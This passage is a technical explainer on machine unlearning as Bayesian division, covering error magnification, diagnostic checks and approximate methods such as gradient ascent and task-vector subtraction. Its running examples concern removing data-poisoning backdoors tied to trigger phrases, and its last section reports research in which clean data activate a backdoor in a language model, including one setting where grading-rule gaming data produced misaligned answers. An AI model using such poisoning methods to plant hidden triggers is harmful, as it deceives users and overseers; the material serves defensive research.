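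Real fits don't have small log errors everywhere, so division may not be safer than multiplication, even though it looks safer by this measure. If a Gaussian's precision is 2% too high, its log error, apart from a constant, is 0.01 at one standard deviation from the mean and 1 at ten. Multiplying Gaussians gives a narrower distribution, while dividing gives a wider one that reaches further into the tails of the original fit. If the removed share is s, the quotient's standard deviation is 1/√(1 − s) times that of the full posterior, or about 4.5 times for s = 0.95.

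The same effect appears in the precisions. Adding positive numbers that are each within 2% of the truth gives a total within 2% of the truth. Subtraction offers no such protection. Suppose that the full posterior has precision 100, the fit is off by 2%, and the erased data contributed exactly 95. The correct remainder is 5, but the error is still 2, which is now 40%. In general,

relative error after division = relative error before / (1 − s).

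An error in the erased data's precision is multiplied by s/(1 − s), the factor from the first section. If the 95 were also wrong by 2%, in the direction that adds to the first error, the combined error would be 78%.

| Removed share | Multiplier 1/(1 − s) | Result of a 2% error | Underestimate that brings the precision to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.2 | 2.4% | 83% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40% | 5% |
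| 100/101 | 101 | 202% | 1% |

The last row is the linear model with the trigger phrase, where a correct removal takes the mean of the trigger's weight from 0.99 back to 0. If the fitted posterior has exactly the right precision but a mean of 1.00, the error is a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to notice in the original model. Division multiplies this error by 101, so the mean of the cleaned weight is 1, the value the attacker wanted. The KL divergence from the correct posterior rises by the same factor, from 0.005 to 0.5.

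Greater accuracy is possible but can require many more samples. The relative error of a variance estimated from T independent Gaussian samples is about √(2/T). Estimating the remaining precision to within 10% takes about 290 samples when division removes one sixth of the precision, and about 2 million when it removes 100/101 of it.

Multiplication can also magnify errors if the parts share a bias. For example, if 100 equally precise subposteriors all have means that are too high by a tenth of their standard deviation, the product's mean is too high by the same amount. But the product's standard deviation is ten times smaller, so the error is now one full standard deviation. Errors that vary independently between parts tend to cancel instead. Division combines only two fits, so its errors don't average out this way.

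### Subtracting the stored fit

How much the error grows depends on which value a developer subtracts. Suppose the developer fits the retained and erased data separately, gets precisions of 4.9 and 96.9 when the true values are 5 and 95, and adds them to get 101.8. Subtracting the true value of 95 leaves 6.8, which is 36% too high. Subtracting the stored value of 96.9 leaves 4.9, which is only 2% too low, because it also removes the erased part's error from the total.

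Anyone who has kept the separate fits can therefore leave out the erased part and multiply the others without magnifying their errors. If the erased data make up only some of a part, that part has to be refitted without them. The fits must also be independent, which rules out expectation propagation's sites. Sharded training applies a similar idea to neural networks.

### What division cannot restore

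If the fitted posterior wrongly assigns zero density to a region, division cannot recover that region, because zero divided by any positive likelihood is still zero.

Suppose the clean data support two modes equally, and the poison makes one of them 10,000 times more probable than the other. The full posterior then gives the suppressed mode a probability of about 0.01%, so a developer who draws 5,000 samples has a 61% chance of getting none from it. Weighting the samples by the inverse of the exact likelihood factor should restore each mode to 50%, but the estimate for the suppressed mode depends on how many samples happen to come from it. The estimate is zero with no samples, 67% with one, and 80% with two.

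Dividing by a fitted distribution that wrongly gives a region almost no probability has the opposite effect, making the quotient there enormous. A product can't grow this way if every factor's density has an upper limit. *Embarrassingly parallel MCMC using deep invertible transformations* (2019) uses this property. It fits each subposterior with a normalising flow, draws samples from one of the fits and weights them by the others, and the weights have a proven upper limit. Weights for division have no such limit, because the reciprocal of a density grows without bound as the density approaches zero.

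## Checks to run before relying on a division

Division can turn an error too small to notice in the original model into a large one in the cleaned model. Four checks catch many of these errors. They range from one that needs only the fitted posterior and the erased data to one that takes several training runs.

### The smallest eigenvalue of the remaining precision

For a Gaussian posterior, the quotient's precision matrix is the full posterior's precision matrix minus that of the erased data. If its smallest eigenvalue is zero or negative, the quotient is improper. The simplest case is ordinary regression with no prior, where the share of precision removed with an observation is that observation's leverage. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that the fit without an observation is unique only if the observation's leverage isn't 1. At a leverage of 1, the observation is the only source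 of information about some combination of the coefficients.

A small positive eigenvalue of the quotient's precision matrix is hard to judge because its size depends on the parameters' units. The prior's precision is a better threshold than zero. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, a correct deletion leaves at least the prior's precision in every direction. If the prior's precision in some direction is 1 and the quotient's is 0.3, the quotient is proper but can't be right.

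In linear regression, the largest removed share is also the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with one row and one column per erased observation. Once the posterior covariance is available, calculating this share for ten deleted observations requires only a 10 × 10 matrix, even if the model is large.

This check does not test the mean. The double division in the five-observation example passes it, with a precision of 4. If the check fails, the first thing to look for is a wrong input, such as a point that was never in the training set, a wrong weight or an outdated site. If the inputs are right, the retained sites need refitting or the model needs retraining.

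### Reweighting samples from the posterior

The next check takes S samples from the full posterior and gives each one the weight 1 / p(E | θ). The weighted samples then represent the quotient. After scaling the weights to add up to one, compute

effective sample size = 1 / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, S, if all the weights are the same, and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. If the poisoned reading in the five-observation example were 4 instead of 11, the effective sample size would be about 12% of S when S is large, or about 460 out of 4,000.

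The effective sample size can be misleadingly high if no sample falls where the weights are enormous, because the remaining weights look even. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) therefore fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights (189 of 4,000). The distribution's shape parameter, the tail index k, measures how heavy the tail is. The weights have a finite mean if k is below 1 and a finite variance if it is below 1/2.

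Their method then replaces the largest weights with the values that the fitted distribution predicts. This adds some bias but keeps the variance finite, so estimates can still be useful when k is above 1/2. They consider the result reliable if

k < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7).

The limit for k is 0.5 for 100 samples, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for anything above about 2,200. Stan's *loo glossary*, which documents a widely used package for leave-one-out cross-validation, uses the same limits. If k is below 0.7 but above the limit for the sample size, drawing more samples may help. The estimates have a large bias when k is between 0.7 and 1, and are not well defined when k is 1 or more.

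### Why the tail index equals the largest removed share

For a Gaussian posterior and a Gaussian likelihood factor, k has a simple meaning. Take one direction and rescale it so that the full posterior has mean 0 and variance 1. Call the rescaled parameter z. The erased data contribute a precision of s, the removed share, so each sample's weight is

w = constant × exp(sz²/2 + bz),

where b depends on where the erased factor has its centre. Far from zero the squared term dominates, so w exceeds a large value t roughly when |z| exceeds √(2 log t / s). A standard Gaussian puts a probability of roughly exp(−z²/2) beyond z. Substituting gives

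P(w > t) ≈ exp(−(log t)/s) = t^(−1/s).

A Pareto tail with index k falls off as t^(−1/k), so k = s. With many directions, the direction with the largest share has the heaviest tail and determines k.

The average of w^r is finite only if rs < 1. For r = 1, the share s must be below 1, which is the condition for a proper quotient. For r = 2, s must be below 1/2, which is the condition for finite variance. *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators* (Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia, 2008) proved a similar condition for deleting any set of observations from a linear regression. *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* (Silva and Zanella, 2022) proved the 1/2 condition for single observations when the prior is Gaussian and the noise level is known.

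The usual limit of 0.7 on k therefore means that the erased data may supply at most 70% of the precision in any direction. The table uses Vehtari and colleagues' rules of thumb, which put the number of samples needed at 10^(1/(1−k)) and the effective sample size of S samples at S/10^(k/(1−k)).

| Largest removed share | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision left, out of 100 | 90 | 40 | 5 |
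| Variance of the weights | finite | infinite | infinite |
| Samples needed | 13 | 320 | 10²⁰ |
| Effective size of 4,000 samples | 3,100 | 130 | 0 |
| Reweighting | reliable | reliable after smoothing | unreliable |

With a share of 0.95, the quotient is a proper Gaussian and passes the eigenvalue check, but no realistic number of samples can represent it.

The weights must cover the whole erased set at once. In the linear model with a trigger phrase, each of the hundred poisoned examples has a share of 1/101, so software that leaves out one example at a time would give each a k of about 0.01. Their combined share is 100/101, which gives a k of 0.99.

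### When valid deletions fail the weight check

An estimate of k from a limited number of samples also depends on how far the posterior has to move. In the original five-observation example, with the poison at 11, the share is 1/6, so k should be 0.17. But the poison has moved the mean by more than four standard deviations, so only about one sample in 64,000 falls below the correct mean of 0.8. With 4,000 samples, the estimated k would be above 1.

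If the posterior is exact, a high k is a reason to divide with the exact formula instead of samples, because the formula still gives the right answer. If the posterior is approximate, a high k is a more serious warning, because the answer lies in a region where the fit may be badly wrong.

Outliers cause a further problem when the model also has to learn the noise level. Epifani and colleagues' theorem then adds a condition on how badly the model fits the erased data. If the noise variance in the five-observation example is unknown and has an inverse-gamma prior with both parameters equal to 1, this condition gives a k of 0.98, although the poison's leverage is only 0.2. The four clean observations agree perfectly, so removing the poison makes a tiny noise level plausible. The samples were drawn with the poison included, which made such a level almost impossible, so the few samples that have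 one get enormous weights.

Models with many parameters can fail even when only one observation is deleted. With a flat prior, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. Silva and Zanella fitted regressions to gene data from 93 bladder-cancer patients and computed k for deleting each patient in turn. With half as many genes as patients, 24% of the patients had a k above 0.7. That share rose to 86% with equal numbers of genes and patients, and to 99% with twice as many genes as patients.

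One remedy is to sample from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors instead of the full posterior. No weight can then exceed 1, so the variance is always finite. In a test with 100 observations and 100 parameters, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of samples, compared with roughly 1/S^0.1 for ordinary reweighting. At the slower rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many samples. Sampling from the mixture takes about as much computation as fitting the original model, but it requires the full dataset and a list of possible deletions chosen in advance. If the mixture isn't available and k is too high, the safe course is to refit the model on the retained data.

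### Deleting in two orders and putting the data back

Consistency tests run the deletion several times and compare the results. The order of deletions shouldn't matter, and learning the deleted data again should restore the original posterior. Montcho and colleagues used these requirements to derive the deletion rule.

Exact division always passes the order test, so a failure points to an approximation or a software bug. For example, suppose someone uses two influence-function steps, both with the original curvature of 6, to remove the poison and one clean observation from the five-observation example. Removing the poison first gives a mean of 1.10, and removing the clean observation first gives 1.38. The correct mean is 0.75, so the errors are 0.35 and 0.63. Both are larger than the 0.28 difference between the two results, which shows that this difference is not an upper limit on the error.

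Re-learning the deleted data can reveal that it was deleted with the wrong weight, provided that the re-learning uses the original training procedure. For example, deleting the poison with twice its proper weight and then re-learning it with the proper weight gives a mean of 0.8 instead of the original 2.5. If the re-learning also used the doubled weight, the mean would return to 2.5 and the test would pass despite the mistake.

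Even a well-designed version of this test misses some errors. If the training set contained the poison twice, deleting and restoring one copy gives back the starting distribution, even though the other copy was never removed. Deleting and restoring a point that was never in the training set does the same. Montcho and colleagues' requirements hold for any starting distribution, so no test based on them can show that the starting distribution was wrong.

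Varying the tuning constant shows how much the result depends on an arbitrary choice, but a result can be stable and still wrong. In the quartic example, the Laplace method puts the new peak at 2/(c − 2), where c is the constant. Doubling c from 50 to 100 moves the peak only from 0.04 to 0.02, but the correct peak is near 0.90. The peak barely moves because a large constant prevents almost any removal.

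If a consistency test fails, the approximation needs improving, for example by updating the curvature after each deletion or refitting the retained sites. Averaging the conflicting results doesn't help, because they can all be wrong in the same direction, as 1.10 and 1.38 are.

### Comparing with retraining on a small scale

Using a smaller model or a subset of the data makes it practical to compare the deletion with retraining. A developer can train the small model on all the data, apply the deletion, and compare the result with models retrained on the retained data alone.

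Training involves random choices, so retrained models differ from one another. The comparison needs several retraining runs with different random seeds. After a good deletion, the model should differ from the retrained ones about as much as they differ from one another.

It also needs a measurement that the erased data affect. Fu and colleagues repeated their image-classifier experiments five times. In one experiment, they erased 3,000 pictures from a single class.

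| Model | Error on erased pictures | Error on test pictures | Accuracy of membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9% ± 1.1 | 31.2% ± 0.5 | 80% ± 4 |
| After deletion | 31.1% ± 1.8 | 31.8% ± 0.7 | 69% ± 5 |
| Retrained | 46.7% ± 1.1 | 31.8% ± 0.7 | 52% ± 1 |

The test error can't show whether the deletion worked, because even the original model's test error is within the normal variation among retrained models. The error on the erased pictures is much more informative. It moved only 44% of the way to the retrained value, and the remaining gap is far larger than the variation between runs. A membership attack, a method for inferring whether a picture was in the training set, also shows that less than half of the effect is gone.

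Five runs are too few to detect a small remaining effect. If results vary by about one percentage point between runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a remaining effect of less than about 1.5 points could easily go unnoticed.

Fu and colleagues' estimate of the KL divergence from the retrained posterior is harder to interpret. They computed it separately for each random seed and averaged the results, which gives an upper bound on the divergence that matters. A retrained model scores exactly zero because it is compared with itself. Comparing retrained models from different seeds would show how much two clean models diverge.

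If a large training set contains 250 poisoned documents, a test on a random 1% sample will include only two or three of them, too few to plant the backdoor, so there would be no backdoor to remove. Keeping all 250 in the sample solves this but makes them a much larger share of the data, so deleting them may disturb ordinary behaviour more than it would in the full model. Running the test at several sample sizes shows whether the result changes with scale.

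If the cleaned model fails at a small scale, there is little reason to trust the same method on the full model. Passing is weaker evidence that the method will work there, because the larger model may store the erased data differently.

### A peak that the fit missed

The eigenvalue, the weights and the consistency tests can all look normal even when the fitted posterior has missed a peak. In the earlier example, the clean data support two peaks equally, and the poison makes one of them 10,000 times more probable. Suppose someone fits a Gaussian to the larger peak. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2021) explains that variational inference tends to produce such a fit because its usual objective favours a single peak.

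If the poison's likelihood factor is almost flat across the larger peak, the division can pass several checks even though the cleaned posterior gives the second peak no probability, when the correct figure is one half. Dividing out the factor hardly changes the precision at the larger peak, so the eigenvalue stays positive. The weights are nearly equal, so the effective sample size is close to S and k is near zero. Deleting in two orders gives the same result, and putting the data back restores the original fit.

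All three checks use only the fitted posterior's samples or curvature, so they cannot detect a second peak that the fit missed. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) describes the same problem with using k to judge a variational fit. If the posterior has two separate peaks and the fit covers only one, the weights are constant and k is zero.

Weighting each sample by p(θ) × p(R | θ) / q(θ) instead, where R is the retained data and q is the fitted posterior, reveals some of the other errors in a fit. These weights target the retained posterior directly, so they also account for errors in q. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) applies similar weights to a small Bayesian neural network whose posterior has several peaks. With 1,000 samples, the effective sample size approached 1,000 as the posterior became more concentrated. But the calculation needs the retained data, and it can't reveal a peak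 that no sample reaches.

A low k also doesn't mean that the fit is accurate without the weights. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) gives an example where k was low even though the fit's covariance was badly wrong, because reweighting could correct the error. If the fit passes this check but is then used without the weights, the error remains.

The best way to look for missing peaks is to repeat the fit from widely scattered starting points, as *Yes, but Did It Work?* recommends. Retraining can find them too. If there are two peaks and each run is equally likely to end at either, the chance that five runs all miss the second is 1 in 32.

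### Models with billions of parameters

A precision matrix for a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. A diagonal approximation is small enough, but its eigenvalues can differ from those of the full matrix.

Reweighting fails for a different reason, which is that small losses in effective sample size multiply across directions. Suppose the erased data supply only 10% of the precision in each of 1,000 directions and don't move the mean. The effective sample size would be 99.4% of the actual number of samples in one direction, but 0.2% over all 1,000, or 8 samples out of 4,000. Vehtari and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a test with 10,000 samples and an upper limit on the weights. By 128 dimensions, only a few samples had any practical weight.

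Weights that include the retained data are even less practical. Evaluating a language model on some text takes about a third as much compute as training on it. If training makes one pass through the data, computing the likelihood of all the retained data at 4,000 settings of the parameters would take about 1,300 times as much compute as retraining.

One partial substitute is to run the eigenvalue check on fewer directions. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) suggests ignoring directions in which the posterior of a neural network is no narrower than the prior. The data added no precision there, so the removed share is zero. Keeping only the directions with the highest curvature would be a mistake, though, because a trigger phrase that occurs in a hundred examples may contribute very little curvature compared with ordinary words, yet have a removed share of 99%.

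Another option is to reweight only the parameters that the deleted data affect. *Influential Observations in Bayesian Regression Tree Models* (2022) reports that reweighting whole samples works badly for models made of many decision trees. A sample with poor values near the deleted observation may have good values everywhere else, and a low weight discounts those too. The paper gives a workable alternative for predictions, but a neural network's parameters are harder to separate this way. If the deletion is confined to a small final layer, the eigenvalue and weight checks are feasible for that layer, but they don't cover the rest of the network.

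The consistency tests are the easiest to run on a large model. A developer can apply the same edits in two different orders, or undo an edit by training on the erased data again, and compare the models' predictions instead of their parameters. This requires only a few extra edits, but it misses the same errors as it does on a small model. Small-scale retraining is also practical, although the result may not carry over to the full model.

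## Gradient ascent, Newton steps and task vectors as approximate division

A large model usually comes as a single set of weights without a posterior, so dividing data out of it requires assuming one first. Several common editing methods amount to division under such an assumption, although their users rarely mention it. Each works as division only if the assumed posterior is roughly right.

### The penalised objective

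Let θ̂ be the trained weights and L(θ) = −log p(E | θ) the loss on the erased data. Assume that the posterior is a Gaussian centred on θ̂, with precision H taken from the curvature of the training loss. Dividing by the likelihood factor adds L(θ) to the log density, so the peak of the quotient maximises

L(θ) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂).

This is Rawat and colleagues' Laplace search with the tuning constant set to 1, and the second term is the penalty for moving away from the old weights. Tanno and colleagues delete data the same way, using elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which they also use to find the harmful examples. For H, they multiply the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is an average of squared gradients, by the number of training examples. The diagonal has only one number per weight and is never negative, but it treats the weights as independent.

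With an exact posterior, the objective would be safe because adding L(θ) to the log posterior would cancel the L(θ) term in the full training loss, leaving the retained loss and the prior. A quadratic penalty matches the full loss only near θ̂. Farther away, the penalty no longer cancels L(θ), which the objective still includes exactly.

In logistic regression, the penalty eventually outgrows the loss, which grows at most in proportion to the distance moved. In a deep network, the loss can outgrow the penalty. For example, doubling every weight in a plain three-layer network without bias terms multiplies the outputs by eight but the penalty by only about four. If the network already misclassifies an erased example, the loss on that example grows with the outputs, so the objective can rise without limit. In directions where the estimate of H is zero, there is no penalty, and the objective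 can rise without limit even in logistic regression.

Optimizing the objective can also overshoot long before it diverges. A retrained classifier might give an erased wrong label a probability of 0.01, which corresponds to a loss of 4.6. Lowering the probability to one in a million raises the loss to 13.8, and the first term rewards that increase too. By then the edit is training the model against the erased data instead of removing their influence.

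One remedy is to penalise changes in the model's predictions as well as in its weights. *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models, using training examples that had little influence on the bad behaviour. The penalty limits damage to predictions on those examples, but computing it requires keeping some of the training data.

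### One Newton step

At the peak of the objective the slope is zero, which gives

θ = θ̂ + H⁻¹∇L(θ).

The unknown θ appears on both sides, so one way to solve the equation is to put a guess on the right, compute the left, and repeat. Starting from θ̂, the first repetition gives

θ̂ + H⁻¹∇L(θ̂).

Tanno and colleagues point out that Newton-step removal is a single iteration towards the optimum of the EWC deletion objective. It also assumes that the gradient of the loss on the erased data stays constant during the step.

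In the five-observation example, successive steps move the mean from 2.5 to 1.08, 0.85 and 0.81, approaching the correct value of 0.8. Each step multiplies the remaining error by the removed share, which is one sixth here. In the linear model with the trigger phrase, the share is 100/101, so one step lowers the trigger's weight only from 0.990 to 0.980, and halving the weight takes about 70 steps. Running one step would do little damage to the model but would leave the backdoor almost intact.

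Using the curvature of the retained data alone (H minus the erased data's curvature) gives the right answer in one step in both examples. But this subtraction magnifies errors by 1/(1 − s), so the faster step needs a much better estimate of the curvature.

Tanno and colleagues compared EWC deletion with the Newton step on image classifiers trained with some wrong labels. They removed the 15% of training examples with the worst influence scores and tried a range of settings for each method. On handwritten digits, EWC deletion gave a considerably better trade-off between fixing failures and preserving correct answers, and it came much closer to the upper reference, which was fine-tuning on the retained data. On CIFAR-10, EWC deletion's best accuracy on the failures was 5% higher than the Newton step's, while the Newton step was less than 1% more accurate on images the model already classified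 correctly.

The researchers stopped both methods early, based on accuracy on the failures used to choose the examples. The comparison therefore measures how well the edits repair a model when someone can monitor accuracy on those failures and stop in time. It doesn't show that the penalised objective has an optimum, or that such an optimum would be a good model.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent drops the curvature altogether and repeats

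θ ← θ + η∇L(θ),

where η is the step size. Khan derives a single step of this kind from the division rule by giving every weight the same fixed variance and ignoring the corrections to the retained sites. The first step therefore still counts as a crude division. Later steps start from wherever the last one ended, so nothing ties the weights to θ̂, and the number of steps takes over the job of the penalty.

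With η = 0.1 in the five-observation example, the mean passes the correct value of 0.8 during the second step. It reaches −11 after ten steps and about −987 after fifty.

Stopping at the right point is even harder when the model has learned the erased data well, because the gradient on that data is close to zero. In the trigger example, suppose each step increases the weight's distance from the attacker's value by 10%. The first 24 steps lower the weight only from 0.99 to 0.90. The next 24 lower it to 0.04, close to the correct value of 0, and ten more lower it to −1.5.

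Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) used gradient ascent as a baseline in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Ascent on toxic comments removed all toxic output from GPT-2 Large, an early language model. But it also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on Wikipedia from 16.4 to more than ten billion, so the model could no longer produce usable text.

### Subtracting a task vector

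Ilharco and colleagues instead proposed a method that needs no gradients at the time of the edit. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted data and call the change in the weights a task vector, τ. They then subtract λτ from the original weights, choosing the scale λ on held-out data.

To see when this is division, let the base model have weights θ₀ and precision H₀. Fine-tuning multiplies in the harmful data's likelihood factor, a Gaussian with precision C, and gives weights θ₁ = θ₀ + τ with precision H₀ + C. For Gaussians, the factor is the fine-tuned posterior divided by the base posterior, so its precision times its mean is

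(H₀ + C)θ₁ − H₀θ₀ = H₀τ + Cθ₁.

Now take a target model with weights θ* and precision P whose training included the same data. Dividing the factor out gives

θ* − (P − C)⁻¹ [ H₀τ + C(θ₁ − θ*) ].

If C is negligible and P equals H₀, this reduces to θ* − τ. Plain subtraction therefore assumes that the harmful data moved the weights without adding any precision, and that the base and target models have the same curvature. *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2023) derives a general formula for combining fine-tuned models and arrives at the same condition, since task arithmetic is the special case where the curvature of the fine-tuning data is zero.

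They also show that when someone recovers a model by subtracting weights, the error is a weighted sum of gradient mismatches, which are differences between the models in the slope of each dataset's loss. The sum includes the mismatch for the retained data, so subtraction can be inaccurate even if the vector describes the harmful data perfectly. Correcting the mismatches with curvature estimates consistently improved results on language models and image classifiers.

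Zero added curvature means a removed share of zero, which is the opposite of a unique trigger phrase.

### Dividing out a factor that was never there

The derivation requires that the target model was trained on the harmful data, but Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the task vector τ from the original pretrained model, which never had that fine-tuning. In the five-observation example, suppose the base model is the posterior from the four clean observations, with mean 0.8. Fine-tuning on the poison moves the mean to 2.5, so τ is 1.7. Subtracting τ from the fine-tuned model's mean returns it to 0.8, but subtracting it from the base model's mean gives −0.9. Dividing the base model exactly by the poison's factor gives a mean of −1.75, the same as dividing the fine-tuned model by that factor twice.

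There is a partial defence. GPT-2's pretraining text probably included many toxic comments, so similar factors were already in the model. But then the vector has the wrong size. Suppose that the target already contains the harmful data once, and a developer fine-tunes it on the same data again to get τ. The correct scale in each direction is

λ = (1 + s)/(1 − s),

where s is the removed share. For the poisoned observation this is 1.4, and for the trigger phrase it is 201. A single λ for the whole network can't be right for both, and one large enough to remove the trigger would wreck everything else.

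The early results were nonetheless good. In GPT-2 Large, subtraction reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. In CLIP, an image model, subtraction lowered average accuracy on eight unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a general photograph benchmark, by 2.6 points. These figures show that the vector points in a useful direction, but not that the edited model resembles one trained without the data, because Ilharco and colleagues were trying to change behaviour and had no such model to match.

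More recent work finds that the side effects vary with the test. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), subtracting weights at a scale of 0.5 lowered accuracy on the targeted task by 22.0 points. It also lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 4.2 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, so testing only on ImageNet would have understated the side effects.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) deals with side effects by separating out what a toxic vector shares with other task vectors and subtracting only the remainder. Accuracy on other tasks fell fastest when the separation used only two vectors and was best preserved when it used all the available ones. Toxic fine-tuning evidently also teaches a model things it needs. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that a large λ can damage general abilities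 and that vectors can interact in ways simple addition doesn't predict.

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) avoids the missing-factor problem by starting from a robot controller trained on several skills, including the one to be removed. But it chooses the smallest scale at which the robot never succeeds at that skill. A controller retrained without the skill might still succeed sometimes by using the other skills, so zero success is a different target from the retained posterior.

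*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) converts steering vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity associated with a trait, into changes to the weights. This isn't a form of division, because the vectors aren't derived from fine-tuning data and so there is no likelihood factor to divide out. The edit may still be useful, but only tests of behaviour can justify it.

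### The order of training

All these derivations assume that training multiplies independent factors, one for each example, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. But developers train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model learns the four clean observations first and the poison second, and each stage keeps only the latest weights, using them as the mean of a Gaussian prior with precision 1. The final mean is 5.9, or 1.9 if the stages are reversed. Bayes' rule gives 2.5 in either order because it carries the accumulated precision forward, whereas this training procedure resets the precision to 1 at each stage.

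Gradient ascent then increases the difference between the two models. With η = 0.1, the first model takes about seven steps to reach the correct value of 0.8, and the second takes about one. After seven steps, the first is at 1.1 and the second is at −6.7.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) proves a general version of this for linear regression with more parameters than data points. When two models are trained on the same data in different orders, gradient ascent moves their predictions apart exponentially, so the same procedure can't bring both to the retrained model. The proof covers long runs of ascent, which developers usually avoid, so the researchers also tested short ones.

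In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the safety data, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn the safety data. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass lowered the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned the safety data last, refusals became more probable. The loss of accuracy on grade-school math problems varied by more than 20% across orderings. The results of two other unlearning methods that use gradients only from the erased data also depended on the order.

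Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods that use only those gradients. It may not apply to methods that also use retained data or a record of the training run.

### Random seeds and flat directions

Training also depends on random initial weights and batch order, so we can't expect a deletion to reproduce one particular retrained model. Tanno and colleagues see this as a reason to edit a model rather than retrain it, because a new run might lose good properties of the original.

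*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each trained model as one sample from the distribution of models that training could have produced. On this view, deleting data should turn a sample from the distribution for all the data into one from the distribution for the retained data. The paper shows that influence functions, which make the same shift as a Newton step, do this approximately.

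The result from Mlodozeniec and colleagues that is closest to division assumes that trained parameters follow a distribution proportional to exp(−β × loss). Reducing one example's weight in the training loss by a small amount ε multiplies this distribution by exp(βε × that example's loss), which divides out part of the example's contribution. They prove that when β is large and ε is small, the influence function gives the best way to shift each sample to match the new distribution. The theorem requires the example's loss to be the same at every global minimum of the training loss. It covers only small changes in an example's weight, so it gives no guarantee for removing a large set at once.

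Fixing the random seed doesn't avoid the problem. In a later version of their paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain that training is so chaotic that a slight change to the dataset can send it to another region, and that removing one example can change the batch assignment of every later example. They also removed 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10 to improve a classifier. Test accuracy rose more when they chose the images by average influence over ten models trained with different seeds than when they chose them separately for each model.

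Flat directions, the changes to the weights that leave the loss the same, are a further difficulty because they leave H without an inverse. Influence functions usually ignore them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that an example's effect on the weights along these directions may never converge and generally depends on the path that training took. In a regression predicting the strength of concrete, the outputs they measured barely depended on the flat directions, so ignoring them did no harm.

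A direction that becomes flat only after the deletion is harder to handle. Suppose the trigger model has no prior, so the hundred poisoned examples supply all the precision for the trigger's weight. Dividing them out leaves a precision of zero and no preferred value. Retraining by gradient descent would leave the weight at its initial value, because no retained example contains the trigger. The initial weights then act as the prior, so removal requires knowing them.

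### Clean data that activate a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can create a backdoor, which is the clearest evidence that examples interact. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

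They found the same pattern in other settings:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Archaic bird names | Adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

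Extra training steps don't explain the German answers, because training on the poison alone for as many steps produced none. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

Their explanation is a ridge regression with one weight for the task, u, and one for the trigger, v. Each poisoned example contains both features, so it supports only their sum. Let there be n poisoned examples and m clean ones that match them in everything but the trigger. Training minimises

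n(u + v − 1)² + (a + m)u² + cv²,

where a and c are penalties that hold the model near its original state. The trigger is only a name, so changing behaviour through it takes a larger change in the weights, and c is much larger than a. With poison alone, the cheapest solution is to attribute the trait to the task. The clean examples show that the task doesn't produce the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation.

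This interaction is compatible with Bayes' rule. The poison's likelihood factor, the term containing n, is the same with or without the clean data, and only its effect on the final weights changes. Dividing by the factor therefore still works, but subtracting a weight change measured in isolation does not. The table applies both methods to the regression, using Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

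| Model | Task weight u | Trigger weight v |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 5,000 poisoned examples | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Trained on these and 100,000 clean examples | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Mixed model minus the poison-only task vector | −0.95 | 0.73 |
| Mixed model with the poison's factor divided out | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the task vector leaves the backdoor nearly intact and worsens the model's performance on an innocent task. A single Newton step with the full curvature does better, lowering v to 0.59, because that curvature also reflects the clean data. These figures were calculated from the regression, not measured in experiments on language models.

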